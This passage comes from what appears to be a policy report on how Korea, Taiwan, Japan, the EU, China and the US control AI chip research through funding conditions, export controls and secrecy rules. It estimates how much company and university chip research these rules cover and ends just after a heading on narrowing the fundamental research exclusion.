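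A second law controls exports of the newest memory technology, whether or not it received public funding. Under the *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022), the minister designates "strategic technologies", and their owners need approval for every export. A strategic technology also automatically becomes a core technology, but a company doesn't have to apply twice because approval under the newer act counts as approval under the older one.

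The government chose eight chip technologies for the first strategic list in November 2022. Four were for memory, three for other chips and one for packaging, according to Asia Economy's *Launch of Advanced Strategic Industry Policy Control Tower*. The memory entries start at 16 nanometres for DRAM and 128 layers for flash, and cover stacking and assembly as well as the memory cells.

Suppose a Korean company wants to share a DRAM process with a partner in China:

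- If the process is an older one on the core list and the company paid for all of the research, it has to report the deal.
- If a state grant helped to pay for the same process, it needs approval.
- If the process is on the strategic list, it needs approval in either case.

High-bandwidth memory would probably need approval even without the strategic list. In 2023 the trade ministry named it among ten leading technologies developed with government research support, according to Asia Economy's *HBM Semiconductor and High-Nickel Cathode Materials... Top 10 Industrial Technology Achievements Announced*. But a company could argue that a state grant for an early version has little to do with the product it sells three generations later. With the strategic list, the ministry can require approval without having to prove that connection.

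### Has Korea moved the line?

Korea still has different rules for state-funded and privately funded technology, though it has changed where the distinction applies. A revision in February 2020 extended it to foreign takeovers, according to the law firm Lee & Ko. Since then, a foreign buyer seeking control of a company with state-funded core technology has needed prior approval. The 2022 act removed the distinction for strategic technologies, for both exports and takeovers.

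Parliament amended the older law again in December 2024, raising penalties. Officials can now require a company to find out whether it holds core technology, and companies that hold it must register, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*. The distinction between approval and notice for core technology still applied when Shin & Kim compared the two regimes in October 2025.

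The government announced more changes on October 19, 2026. According to 주 (2026), in *국가핵심기술 심사대상 해외법인 매각·철수, 외국인 M&A 확대*, it plans to review sales and closures of Korean companies' foreign subsidiaries, as well as takeovers by foreigners through a Korean company. Damages for a leak would cover at least what the victim spent developing the technology. The plan would also tighten security for research projects on core technology, but it would not change the funding line.

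Korea is also strengthening laws that are not tied to funding. Its espionage offences used to cover only North Korea. According to AsiaOne's *South Korea's expanded espionage law takes effect* (2026), they have covered all foreign countries since September 13, 2026, partly because the government wants to protect chip technology.

### How well Korea enforces its rules

A company that ignores an order to stop or reverse an export of core technology can owe up to 10 million won a day. That was about $7,700 at the exchange rate in CSET's translation, a trivial sum for Samsung, so deterrence must come mostly from the order itself and the possibility of criminal charges. The strategic technology law has no daily penalty, but it adds stricter controls on key staff, including limits on changing jobs.

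Enforcement looks weakest in research that the state pays for directly. Korea classes some state-funded projects as security projects because a leak could damage the country, and foreign researchers need clearance before joining them. In data obtained by Choi Soo-jin, an opposition member of parliament, only three of 31 cases involving foreign researchers had proper approval in advance, according to 박 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 국가 R&D 보안 '구멍'…외국인 연구원 사전 승인 31건 중 3건뿐*.

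One large company put French and British researchers on a helicopter gearbox project and submitted hiring documents instead of minutes from a security review. The ministry argued that a review by an organisation's head could be enough, but Choi's office disputed this. At a national university, a foreign researcher joined in July 2024, but the approval process didn't take place until April 2025. The ministry had first told parliament that nobody had bypassed the reviews, then acknowledged that 16 people had received approval only afterwards.

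The 31 cases were the ones under investigation, so 3 in 31 may not be typical of all security projects, and none of the examples described was a chip project. Still, the cases suggest that a strict grant condition can fail at the first step if nobody checks the paperwork before work begins.

In August 2026, South Korea's science ministry presented plans to create a class of "sensitive" projects, between security projects and ordinary ones, and to have more institutions draw up security measures (Edaily, *'민감과제' 신설해 기술 유출 막는다…정부 연구보안 대책 확대*, 2026). The plans would widen the conditions on state-funded research, but not on research that companies fund alone.

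### Taiwan's 50% threshold

Taiwan's funding rule restricts travel rather than exports. Under Article 9 of its law on relations with China (*臺灣地區與大陸地區人民關係條例*, 全國法規資料庫), anyone whose work on a "national core key technology" has enough government funding needs permission to enter mainland China. A panel from the interior ministry, the National Security Bureau and other agencies decides whether to grant it. The requirement continues for three years after the funding ends or the person leaves the job.

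The statute left the amount of funding to Taiwan's science council. The council's regulation, *政府機關(構)委託補助出資國家核心關鍵技術計畫認定辦法*, sets two conditions. The project's actual or expected results must include a technology on the official list, and more than half of its budget must come from government bodies.

The regulation's drafters gave legal reasons for choosing 50% and didn't argue that a technology becomes more dangerous when the state's share passes half. Taiwan's constitution protects freedom of movement, so the rule had to interfere with it as little as possible, and people had to be able to tell in advance whether it applied to them. Several existing laws, including those on state-owned companies and public procurement, already used 50% to decide when the state had a large enough interest.

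The drafters allowed agencies to apply the test to a whole project, a subproject or one component, depending on where the sensitive technology is. Suppose the government pays $40 million of a $100 million project, including $20 million of the $30 million spent on designing an AI chip. Its share is 40% of the whole project but 67% of the chip design. The chip's designers could therefore need permission even though most of the project's funding is private.

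When the official list changes, the process works as follows:

1. Within three months, each funding agency goes through its planned, current and recently ended projects.
2. If a project seems to meet both conditions, a panel of at least five specialists and officials examines it and invites the lead researcher to explain the work.
3. If the panel confirms that the rule applies, the organisation doing the research names the lead researcher and everyone whose work on the technology gives them access to its secrets.
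4. The agency sends the names to the immigration authorities and tells the people concerned.

The rule therefore binds particular researchers, not their whole company. A listed researcher normally has to apply at least seven working days before leaving, and needs permission even to change planes in China, according to the official flowchart *從事涉及國家核心關鍵技術人員赴陸納管及造冊通知作業*. Acceptable reasons include visiting close family in China and work-related exchanges. Going without permission carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, according to the National Immigration Agency form that agencies use to register names, *涉及國家核心關鍵技術業務人員（含離職或受委託、補助、出資終止人員）建檔名冊*. It isn't clear how often, if ever, Taiwan has imposed this fine.

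### Who falls below half

Taiwan's official list covers AI hardware. In December 2023 it named 22 technologies, including chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres or finer. A year later it added ten more, among them chip design for AI computing, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). But listing alone doesn't bring a technology under the travel rule, and TSMC pays for its own manufacturing research. If TSMC spent $1 billion on a new process, the government would have to contribute more than $500 million before the engineers needed permission to travel.

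When Taiwan's government announced the first list, an official said manufacturers believed their business wouldn't be affected, ThePrint reported. They were probably right about the rule on travel to China. DIGITIMES gives the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a large state-backed laboratory, and Taiwan's space agency as examples of organisations whose people need approval. But an engineer who left a listed ITRI project for TSMC would still need permission to visit China for the next three years, whoever paid for the new work.

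Taiwan protects companies' own technology through its National Security Act, which makes it a crime to steal or leak trade secrets in core key technologies for the benefit of China or another foreign power. The act applies regardless of how much public funding the technology received. In August 2025 prosecutors used it to charge three engineers over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. The case involved a Japanese equipment supplier, so a rule about travel to China wouldn't have helped even if it had applied.

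Taiwan has a separate system for projects it classes as national core technology research. The funding agency must write that status into the grant contract, according to a comparison by Academia Sinica (2025), Taiwan's national academy. The funded institution must then control who takes part and what happens to the results and data, and cooperate with inspections. These terms apply to the project, whereas the travel rule applies to a person wherever they work next.

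### Japan: subsidies and secret patents

Japan has put most of its public chip money into a few large projects, including TSMC's factories in Kumamoto and Rapidus, a new company that is trying to make 2-nanometre chips. The industry ministry approves a plan for each subsidised factory. The company must expect to keep producing for at least ten years, and the ministry can demand repayment if the company breaks the terms.

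Since 2024 the ministry has required companies that receive subsidies for chips and some other strategic products to guard against technology leaks. A recipient has to identify the technology that gives the product its edge, limit access to staff who need it, and take precautions with suppliers and departing employees. It must also consult the ministry before transferring that technology abroad, which gives officials a chance to object before the question of a formal export licence arises. The terms cover the subsidised product rather than all the company's research. There is no well-known case of a chipmaker repaying a subsidy over a leak, which is unsurprising because the terms are so new.

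Japan's patent system relies mostly on a general law, the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. Under the Act, the patent office has screened applications in 25 sensitive fields since May 2024. It sends worrying ones to the Cabinet Office, which can order the applicant to keep the invention secret for up to a year at a time. The applicant may not publish the invention, use it without permission or withdraw the application to escape the order. Disclosure can lead to up to two years in prison. The government compensates applicants for losses caused by the order.

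Public money also affects which inventions the government can keep secret. Some of the 25 fields have many civilian uses, and secrecy could seriously harm business. In those fields, the government can order secrecy only if the invention was for military use or came from a state body or state-commissioned research. A company working under a government contract might therefore be unable to publish a civilian invention that it could have published if it had paid for the work itself. This has little effect on AI chips, because the list includes certain semiconductor light detectors but not ordinary processors or memory.

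### The European Union: who may join

The EU mainly controls who may take part in the research it funds. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, is open to partners from most of the world. But Article 22(5) of the programme's founding regulation lets the European Commission restrict a call for proposals when the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security are at stake. The Commission can limit the call to organisations in EU countries, or also admit those in a few chosen partner countries. It can also exclude an EU-based company controlled from elsewhere, unless the company gives satisfactory guarantees.

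The Commission has also aimed this clause at countries other than China. In 2021 it proposed to keep British, Swiss and Israeli groups out of some quantum research. A separate rule in recent work programmes bars organisations established in China from "innovation actions" in any field. These are the projects closest to the market.

The Chips Joint Undertaking pools money from companies, the EU and its member countries for chip research, including pilot lines where companies and universities can test new processes. It can use the same restrictions, and whether they apply is set out in each call for proposals. A Chinese-owned chip designer in Germany might therefore qualify for funding under one call but not another.

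These rules take effect when an organisation applies for money, and they bind the members of the project. Officials enforce them mostly by rejecting ineligible applicants, so they rarely need to penalise a breach. When they do, they can cut the grant or end an organisation's participation. Members can still work with an excluded company outside the project at their own expense, subject to export controls.

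Some grants also let the Commission object if a participant wants to transfer its results, or license them exclusively, to an organisation outside the EU and its associated countries. This right can last for four years after the project. It doesn't stop publication, and Horizon Europe requires free access to papers.

### China: public money and state direction

Several public bodies in China fund different stages of chip research. NSFC, the state science foundation, pays for university work on new devices and materials. The science ministry runs larger programmes with set technical goals, and one of the best known has supported Chinese chipmaking machinery since the late 2000s. The Chinese Academy of Sciences does chip research in its own institutes. Provinces and cities also provide grants and cheap land, and buy shares in local companies.

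The largest sums come from the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which has raised money three times:

| Phase | Year | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | about 139 billion yuan |
| Second | 2019 | about 204 billion yuan |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The fund buys shares in chip companies, which spend much of the money on factories and equipment, so it isn't a research budget. Its investors include local governments and state-owned banks and companies as well as the central government. Adding the fund to NSFC grants would greatly exaggerate public spending on research. The trade group's 30% average for the public share abroad includes Chinese tax relief, so it isn't a measure of research budgets either.

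Official statistics understate the government's share of Chinese R&D. They put it below a fifth, but they count spending by state-owned companies as business money. State shareholders, including the Big Fund, own large stakes in SMIC, China's leading foundry, and in the flash memory maker YMTC. The government can influence research at both companies through its shares, the appointment of managers, and internal Communist Party committees. Even Huawei, which is formally owned by its employees, has strong reasons to follow national plans, because state bodies are among its customers and partners. Research grants are therefore a poor guide to how much control the Chinese state has.

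China has at least one clear funding rule on data. Under measures the State Council issued in 2018, researchers with government funding must hand over their scientific data before the project can close. If a foreign journal wants the data behind a paper, the authors must first submit them to their own institution. Privately funded researchers have to hand over data only if the data involve state secrets, national security or the public interest.

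China's other limits mostly apply regardless of who funded the research. Anyone who wants to file a foreign patent on an invention made in China must first submit it to a secrecy review. Companies need a licence to export technologies on a restricted list and may not export those on a prohibited list. The state secrets law can block publication altogether, and it defines secrets so broadly that a cautious institute may withhold a paper without being asked.

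These limits don't stop most chip research from being published, since China publishes more chip papers than any other country. It is unknown how often officials block papers, because a successful block leaves no public trace. The best-documented enforcement concerns the money itself. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had run the Big Fund, including its former president, Ding Wenwu.

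### What a funding threshold can do

To compare the Korean and Taiwanese rules, suppose a company spends $100 million on a chip technology that is on the relevant official list.

| Rule | No public money | $10 million | $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, export of core technology | Report | Approval | Approval |
| Korea, export of strategic technology | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| Taiwan, travel to China by listed staff | No permission needed | No permission needed | Permission |
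| Taiwan, leak of core trade secrets to China | Crime | Crime | Crime |

A threshold of one half is easy to understand and to defend in court, but leading chip companies will almost never meet it. An agency and a company could also avoid the rule by agreeing on a 49% grant. Korea's rule has no percentage to bargain over and can cover a company that received only a very small grant. However, engineers build each generation of memory on the last, so someone has to decide whether an old grant still counts.

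A company that turns down an American factory award avoids the guardrails entirely, but a Korean company that turns down a research grant still has to report its exports of core technology, and the minister can still block them on security grounds. A general Korean law controls the technology whether or not it was publicly funded, and the funding determines only how strict the procedure is. Korean companies therefore gain less by avoiding public money than they would under an all-or-nothing condition.

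The argument for tying rules to public funding is that the public has a claim on what it paid for, so the state may reasonably ask more of those who took its money. That is a fair reason for the Korean minister to weigh jobs and exports before a state-funded technology leaves the country. But public funding is a much weaker guide to how much damage a leak would do, since a process that Samsung paid for itself is just as useful to a rival. Korea dropped the funding test for the technologies it considered most important, and Taiwan never used one for trade secret theft.

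## How much AI chip research falls outside both kinds of rule?

About 2% of American chip companies' research spending probably falls outside both funding conditions and export controls, and at most about 10% does. Among published papers on new AI hardware, the share is between 15% and 48%. Funding conditions alone leave out over 99% of company research spending if they apply only to federally funded projects, and about 65% if they apply to every company with a CHIPS Act factory award. These figures are this report's own calculations from survey data and company accounts, and most are rough.

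### Which rules cover which research

| Research | Funding conditions | Export controls | Publication restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished company research | Only if the company took an award | Yes | Rarely |
| Published company research | Only if the company took an award | No, for what it publishes | Rarely |
| Open university research with public money | Yes | No | Rarely |
| University research under restrictions | Yes, if the money is public | Yes, until the restriction ends | Yes, under the contract |
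| University research without public money | Rarely | No, if the group is free to publish | Rarely |
| Research abroad | Mostly the local government's | Sometimes | Mostly the local government's |

A "yes" under export controls means that the EAR cover the results, but whether sharing them requires a licence depends on the technology and the recipient. "Rarely" in the last column refers mainly to secrecy orders on patent applications. University groups without public money occasionally come under funding conditions because some rules apply to the researcher or the whole university. For example, the Defense Department told 30 universities to review their foreign partnerships.

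None of these rules normally covers the contents of a paper published by a company that has taken no award, or by a university group that works openly with a charity's money. Anyone can read the results, including a laboratory in Beijing. The main things outside the rules are therefore the choice of partners during the work and anything the partners learn from each other but leave out of the paper.

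### If conditions bind only the funded project

The low estimate assumes that conditions cover only the work the government pays for. In the 2022 survey, the government paid for $71 million of the $49,330 million of R&D that American chip companies performed, or 0.14%, which leaves 99.86% outside the conditions.

Adding the companies that build chipmaking machines hardly changes the federal share. The federal government paid for $14 million of their $5,349 million of R&D in 2021, according to NCSES. For these companies and the chip companies combined, the federal share that year was 0.18%.

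The small share of research that funding conditions do cover may come with fairly strict terms. Across all industries, 96% of the federal R&D money that companies received in 2023 came through contracts and 4% through grants and other agreements, according to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. The Defense Department supplied 78% of the money and the NSF just $42 million. Clauses that require approval before publication appear mostly in defence contracts, so a chip company with federal money is more likely to face such a clause than a professor with an NSF grant.

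The same assumption gives a very different result for universities, with 45% of R&D spending outside project-level federal conditions. Federal money paid for $59.7 billion of the $108.8 billion that universities spent on R&D in all fields in 2023. Universities paid for 25% of the total from their own funds, according to the National Science Board, and businesses and state and local governments each paid for 5% or 6%.

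The strictest partnership rules cover much less university R&D than the federal government funds. The Defense Department funded $9.05 billion of university R&D that year and NASA funded $2.3 billion, together about 10% of all university R&D. Most other federal funding comes with disclosure rules but no general ban on Chinese partners. The 10% figure may be too low for chip research, because the Defense Department probably funds a larger share of electrical engineering than of university R&D overall, which includes medicine.

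The amount of university research that companies fund is harder to estimate. In one survey, companies reported paying American universities $355 million for R&D in 2023. Universities' answers to a different survey imply that businesses paid for $5 billion or more. The two surveys must be counting different things, and the gap is a good reason not to put a precise figure on university research done without public money.

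### If conditions bind the whole company

The high estimate counts a company's entire R&D budget as covered if the company has a CHIPS Act factory award. This overstates the guardrails' reach, because they limit only certain partnerships within that research.

The budgets below are approximate and worldwide. They cover each company's fiscal year closest to calendar 2024, so that all eight can be compared over roughly the same period.

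| Company | R&D spending | Factory award |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $25.7 billion | Yes |
| Intel | $16.5 billion | Yes |
| Nvidia | $12.9 billion | No |
| Broadcom | $9.3 billion | No |
| Qualcomm | $8.9 billion | No |
| AMD | $6.5 billion | No |
| TSMC | $6.4 billion | Yes |
| Micron | $3.4 billion | Yes |

For the six American companies, the calculation is:

1. Together they spent $57.5 billion.
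2. Intel and Micron, which have factory awards, spent $19.9 billion of that, or 35%.
3. Nvidia, Broadcom, Qualcomm and AMD spent the other $37.6 billion, or 65%, outside the guardrails.

With Samsung and TSMC included, the guardrails cover $52 billion of $89.6 billion, or 58%. Samsung's budget inflates that share because it also pays for research on phones, televisions and much else. Without Samsung, the share is 41%. Counting TSMC's whole budget is also questionable, because the award went to its Arizona subsidiary.

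Companies don't usually report how much of their R&D takes place in the United States. In 2023, companies across all industries did 82% of their self-funded R&D at home. If the six American chip companies did the same, they spent about $47 billion in the United States, with about $16 billion under the guardrails and $31 billion outside them. Several of them have large engineering teams in India and Israel, so the true domestic figures may be lower. The 65% would stay the same only if companies with and without awards did similar shares of their research abroad.

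Counting smaller recipients such as GlobalFoundries would raise the covered share slightly. The share might have risen further if the government had gone ahead with a planned competition for money to build commercial R&D facilities, because those awards would have come from the part of the act with the guardrails. The CHIPS office suspended the competition because companies wanted far more money than it had left, according to SIA's *2024 State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2024).

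Nvidia's growth has since reduced the share. The company spent $18.5 billion on R&D in the year to January 2026, up 43% from the year before, according to *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. Using that figure and leaving the other budgets unchanged, the guardrails cover 32% of the six companies' spending. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* shows another $6.3 billion in R&D spending in the three months to April 2026. At that pace for a full year, the covered share would be 28%. The share can fall without any rule change if spending grows faster at companies outside the guardrails than at those inside.

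The high estimate also depends heavily on Intel, which may no longer be subject to the clawback on joint research. If it isn't, Micron is the only one of the six American companies that still is, and the share falls from 35% to 6%.

### Research that only export controls cover

Export controls cover most of what funding conditions miss, because they apply to companies' unpublished research regardless of who paid for it. To estimate how much research falls under neither kind of rule, we need to know what share of their research the companies publish or intend to publish. No survey measures this, but two rough methods give a range.

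The first method gives an upper limit. Basic and applied research made up about 10% of chip companies' R&D in 2021, and the rest was development, which companies rarely publish in any detail. If they published all of their basic and applied research and none of their development, about 10% of their R&D would be outside the EAR. The true share must be well below that, because companies keep much of their applied research secret.

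The other method starts from the number of papers. The ten companies with the most chip papers publish a total of about 220 a year. If each paper reveals $5 million worth of research, which is probably too high for most of them, that comes to $1.1 billion, or about 2% of the $49.3 billion that American chip companies spent in 2022. Including the foreign companies among the ten makes 2% too high as an American figure, but leaving out papers from companies outside the top ten makes it too low.

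If companies with and without awards publish similar shares of their research, the dollars divide as follows:

| Share of company R&D spending | Conditions bind projects | Conditions bind companies |
|---|---|---|
| Under funding conditions | 0.14% | 35% |
| Under export controls only | 90% to 98% | 59% to 64% |
| Under neither | 2% to 10% | 1% to 7% |

The middle row is by far the largest either way. For this research, the government can control who receives the results but has no grant or award through which to set other conditions. For example, it can require a licence before Nvidia shares an accelerator design with a Chinese company, but it has no funding agreement it could use to make Nvidia disclose its foreign partners.

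Export controls can still be expensive for a company that has taken no award. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The charge was about a quarter of Nvidia's R&D spending that year. The controls influenced what Nvidia chose to design and then removed much of the market for it, although they didn't forbid any of the research behind the chip.

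### Counting papers instead of dollars

The picture changes completely if we count papers:

1. Governments probably supported between 52% and 85% of the published papers on new AI hardware.
2. The other 15% to 48% had no government money, so project-level funding conditions didn't apply to them.
3. The authors published all of these papers, so the EAR don't cover their contents.
4. The whole 15% to 48% is therefore under neither kind of rule.

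Company-wide conditions make almost no difference to the share of chip papers covered. Samsung and Intel wrote 429 of the roughly 95,000 chip papers in the Emerging Technology Observatory's current count, less than 0.5%. Putting all ten leading companies under the guardrails would add at most 1.4 percentage points. Measured in dollars, though, moving from project-level to company-wide conditions raised the covered share from 0.14% to 35%.

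The results differ so much because companies spend most of the money and universities write most of the papers. Each year, Intel published about 26 chip papers in that count and spent $16.5 billion on R&D, or more than $600 million per paper. A university group might produce a paper for a few hundred thousand dollars. The two also do different work. Universities spent 63% of their R&D money on basic research in 2023 and 10% on development, while chip companies spent about 90% on development.

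The 52% to 85% range is rough, and it includes support from any government. A paper with Chinese state funding counts as publicly supported even though no American condition applies to it. Conditions on American federal grants could reach at most 4% to 10% of the world's chip papers.

Spending is a better measure than papers of how much research a limit on joint research affects, because companies never publish some of that work. Papers are the better measure for a rule requiring approval before publication, which would affect only work that people want to publish.

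### Research abroad

Companies based outside the United States make about half of the world's chip sales. SIA (2025) puts the American share at 50.4% in 2024, followed by South Korea with 21.1% and the EU with 9.2%. If research spending were proportional to sales, foreign firms would do around half of the world's company chip research. American companies probably spend more of their revenue on research than most foreign rivals do, so the foreign share may be somewhat smaller.

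In Taiwan, as in the United States, conditions on public money would miss most research because the private sector funds most of it. Companies put NT$981 billion into R&D of all kinds in 2025 and the government put in NT$157 billion, or 14% of the total, according to *Taiwan's R&D investment reaches NT$1.13 trillion in 2025* (Chuang, 2026). TSMC alone spent more on R&D in 2024 than the Taiwanese government did in 2025.

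American export controls cover some of this foreign research because it uses American tools, software or components. It isn't possible to say how much, because companies don't publish which projects at foreign laboratories use controlled American technology. Some research that no American rule covers is still subject to local laws, such as South Korea's laws on core technology, so a worldwide figure for research under no rule at all would be little better than a guess.

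### How far the estimates move

| Change to the calculation | Project-level conditions cover | Company-wide conditions cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% | 35% |
| Count tax credits as public money | 0.14% | 35% |
| Add $10 billion of chip design by cloud companies | 0.12% | 29% |
| Count only work aimed at AI | 0% to 1.4% | 20% to 30% |

Counting tax credits as public funding raises the public share from 0.14% to about 10%. BCG and SIA put the average American tax incentive for R&D at 9.5%, which comes to $4.7 billion of tax relief on the $49.3 billion spent in 2022. But the credits put no conditions on research partners or papers, so using the 10% figure to estimate how much research the government can influence through existing conditions would overstate it about seventyfold.

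Cloud companies such as Google and Amazon don't report what they spend on chip design, so the $10 billion in the table is an assumption. It is about a fifth of the $49.4 billion in R&D performed in 2022 by companies classified under data processing and hosting, although the survey may count some of the largest cloud companies in other industries. The federal government paid for $33 million of that R&D, an even smaller share than in chips. None of the big cloud companies appears to have a factory award, so the more they spend on chip design, the smaller the covered share becomes.

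The test for AI work is the least reliable of these. Chip companies did an estimated $5.1 billion of AI R&D in 2022, about a tenth of their total R&D, but more than half of that estimate comes from statistical adjustments for companies that didn't answer. The federal government paid for between zero and 1.4% of the AI work, depending on how much of its $71 million went to AI. Figures for all industries suggest that the federal share is small. In 2023 companies performed about $65 billion of AI R&D in the United States, and all outside funders, including other companies, paid for less than 4% of it. Those figures also depend heavily on statistical adjustments.

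The $5.1 billion is probably too low for AI-relevant hardware. The survey let companies report the same work under several technologies or under none, and chip companies reported $28.6 billion of nanotechnology R&D, more than five times what they reported for AI. A company could easily report work on the transistors in an AI accelerator as nanotechnology and not AI. Nvidia alone spent $8.7 billion on R&D worldwide in the year to January 2024. The $5.1 billion is also out of date, since reported AI R&D across all industries grew by about 75% between 2022 and 2023.

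For company-wide conditions, the AI estimate therefore applies assumed AI shares to the companies' research budgets. Suppose AI accounts for all of Nvidia's research, half of AMD's, Broadcom's and Micron's, and a quarter of Intel's and Qualcomm's. AI research then totals $28.9 billion, and Intel and Micron do $5.8 billion of it, or 20%. If half of Intel's research is for AI, their share rises to 30%. It stays below 35% as long as AI makes up a smaller part of research at Intel and Micron than at the four design companies, which is almost certainly true because Nvidia is one of the four.

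## Would wider or stricter rules reach more of the research that matters?

Wider funding conditions or tighter limits on open research would cover more research, but probably not much more of what makes AI chips hard to copy. Today's chips are hard to copy mostly because of companies' machines and unpublished manufacturing processes, which export controls already cover. Improving those controls therefore looks more useful than adding rules for open research, although it isn't clear how much chip controls have slowed China so far.

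### How EUV lithography left American hands

Few people at first took seriously the idea behind EUV lithography, which is used to print the finest patterns on AI chips. In 1986, researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs proposed a forerunner of the technology to the US government. A reviewer replied that features a tenth of a micron wide "would never be needed" in silicon chips, according to VerWey (2024) in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT met similar disbelief that year. ASML's *Making EUV* says the US Energy Department later paid for research at its Livermore and Sandia laboratories, after William Brinkman of Bell Labs made the case for it.

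| Date | Who paid | Amount | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2005 | DARPA | about $1 billion | Its advanced lithography programme |
| 1992 | Intel | $200 million | Its own EUV research |
| 1997 | Intel and other chip companies | $250 million | EUV research at three Energy Department laboratories |
| 2012 | Intel, Samsung and TSMC | $6 billion | EUV development at ASML, in return for shares |

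The Energy Department stopped funding its EUV programme in the 1990s as it cut its budget. Intel then led a consortium that agreed to pay the federal laboratories' full costs for the research. The consortium began negotiating with Nikon, a Japanese company that had half the world market for lithography machines. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) describes the dispute that followed. Critics feared that Nikon would use the laboratories' technology to drive its American competitors, which had less than 10% of the market, out of business. The consortium's supporters replied that it had the right to choose the best supplier because it was paying for the work.

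Although the companies were paying, the government could set terms because the research took place in its laboratories and it had written a "net U.S. benefit" clause into the agreement. The government kept Japanese lithography companies out. The Dutch company ASML joined in 1999 after promising to build a large American factory, buy 55% of its machines' components from American suppliers and share the results of its European research.

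The conditions didn't save the American lithography industry. In 2001 ASML bought SVG Lithography, the last American maker of lithography machines, and the US government approved the sale after a national security review. Nikon gave up on EUV in 2011, which left ASML as the only supplier. The consortium's former head later said that shutting out Japanese suppliers had prevented real competition. That only partly explains why ASML became the sole supplier, since Nikon had also chosen a rival technology and ASML had made good acquisitions and raised money from its customers.

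ASML's monopoly later made EUV much easier to control, because the Dutch government alone could keep the machines out of China. The machines' American components also helped bring them under US export controls. But VerWey points out that officials had set the terms mainly to stop taxpayers' money from benefiting foreign industry, not to keep technology from a rival.

VerWey concludes that governments can do the most to promote a technology at the stage when they can do the least to protect it. EUV lithography is only one case, and it succeeded, but the technologies that failed support the same conclusion. In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates for the next generation of lithography. If officials had restricted only the top three, they would have protected X-ray, electron and ion methods that chipmakers never adopted for mass production, and left EUV unrestricted.

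### Early ideas or manufacturing know-how?

Intel's experience suggests that manufacturing know-how matters more than early ideas for today's AI chips. Intel spent heavily on EUV for two decades, and the consortium it led owned the rights to the inventions it paid for. But Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products made with EUV in 2019, while Intel didn't start using it in production until 2023, after years of trouble with its manufacturing processes.

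The light source was the hardest part of EUV and the last big problem engineers solved. It generates light by hitting 50,000 tiny drops of tin a second with a laser. Researchers published relatively few papers about it, and VerWey suggests that companies kept the work secret, so a rule about publication would have missed most of it.

Even in the early years of EUV, university grants would have covered only a small part of the field. Kinoshita later named about 300 people who had made important contributions to EUV by the mid-1990s. Roughly 60% worked in industry, 30% in government laboratories and 10% at universities. If funding conditions had applied to everyone outside industry, they would have covered about 40% of the people he named.

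Early ideas matter more for possible successors to today's chips, such as photonic processors, because nobody yet has a manufacturing process to protect. Governments also pay for much of that research. But most possible successors fail, so a rule covering this research would mostly restrict work that never affects AI.

### Conditions on tax credits, purchases and shares

The most direct way to extend funding conditions would be to attach them to government support that chip designers already receive. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom appear to have no CHIPS Act award, but they can claim the general tax credit for R&D. If Congress made that credit conditional on a company avoiding joint research with certain Chinese organisations, and every company kept claiming it, the share of research under company-wide conditions at the six large American chip companies would rise from 35% to 100%.

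However, companies could give up the credit. Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on R&D in the year to January 2026. At the average American incentive of 9.5%, it would save at most about $1.8 billion in tax, and less if it did some of the research abroad. By comparison, the licence requirement for a single chip, the H20, led to a $4.5 billion charge. Nvidia would probably accept a ban on a few research partners to keep the credit, but give it up if a condition threatened a large part of its sales.

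A narrow condition would therefore reach more research than a strict one. The narrow condition would still be hard to enforce, because tax officials would have to decide whether an exchange between two groups of engineers counted as joint research.

Congress has recently used government purchasing in a similar way for biotechnology. The BIOSECURE Act, part of the defence act for 2026, stops agencies from buying equipment or services from certain biotechnology companies, according to Mayer Brown. It also bars federal contractors and grant recipients from using them in federal work, but allows up to five years to adjust existing contracts. A similar law for chips could require suppliers to avoid certain research partners. But if it covered only federal work, a supplier could keep the same partners for other work.

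Owning shares in a chip company gives the government little control over the company's research unless it also negotiates special rights, and it creates a conflict of interest. In August 2025, BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. Former officials objected to exchanging national security decisions for revenue. A government that owns shares in a chip company has a similar reason to approve the company's exports, because higher sales make the shares more valuable.

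There is little good evidence on how often people refuse money with conditions. Leonard Adleman turned down the NSA's money in 1980, but he could get a grant from the NSF instead. ASML accepted demanding terms to join the EUV consortium, and the German chipmaker Infineon offered $10 million to get in. Companies also asked for far more CHIPS Act money for R&D facilities than the government had left, even though it came with the guardrails. These examples suggest that companies accept conditions when they badly want the money or access, but the examples don't include companies that never applied.

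Universities depend more on federal money, and agencies are already tightening their terms. In July 2026 the NSF moved from approving projects with flagged Chinese institutions case by case to banning them (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The ban also covers the institutions' employees.

More conditions won't help much if agencies don't enforce the ones they have. In May 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party criticised NASA's enforcement of the Wolf Amendment, which bans two-way cooperation with China. The committee also said universities did not seem to verify or enforce the terms adequately, according to Ropes & Gray's *U.S. House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026). The amendment has been in force since 2011, so inexperience can't fully explain the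 problems the committee described.

### Narrowing the fundamental research exclusion

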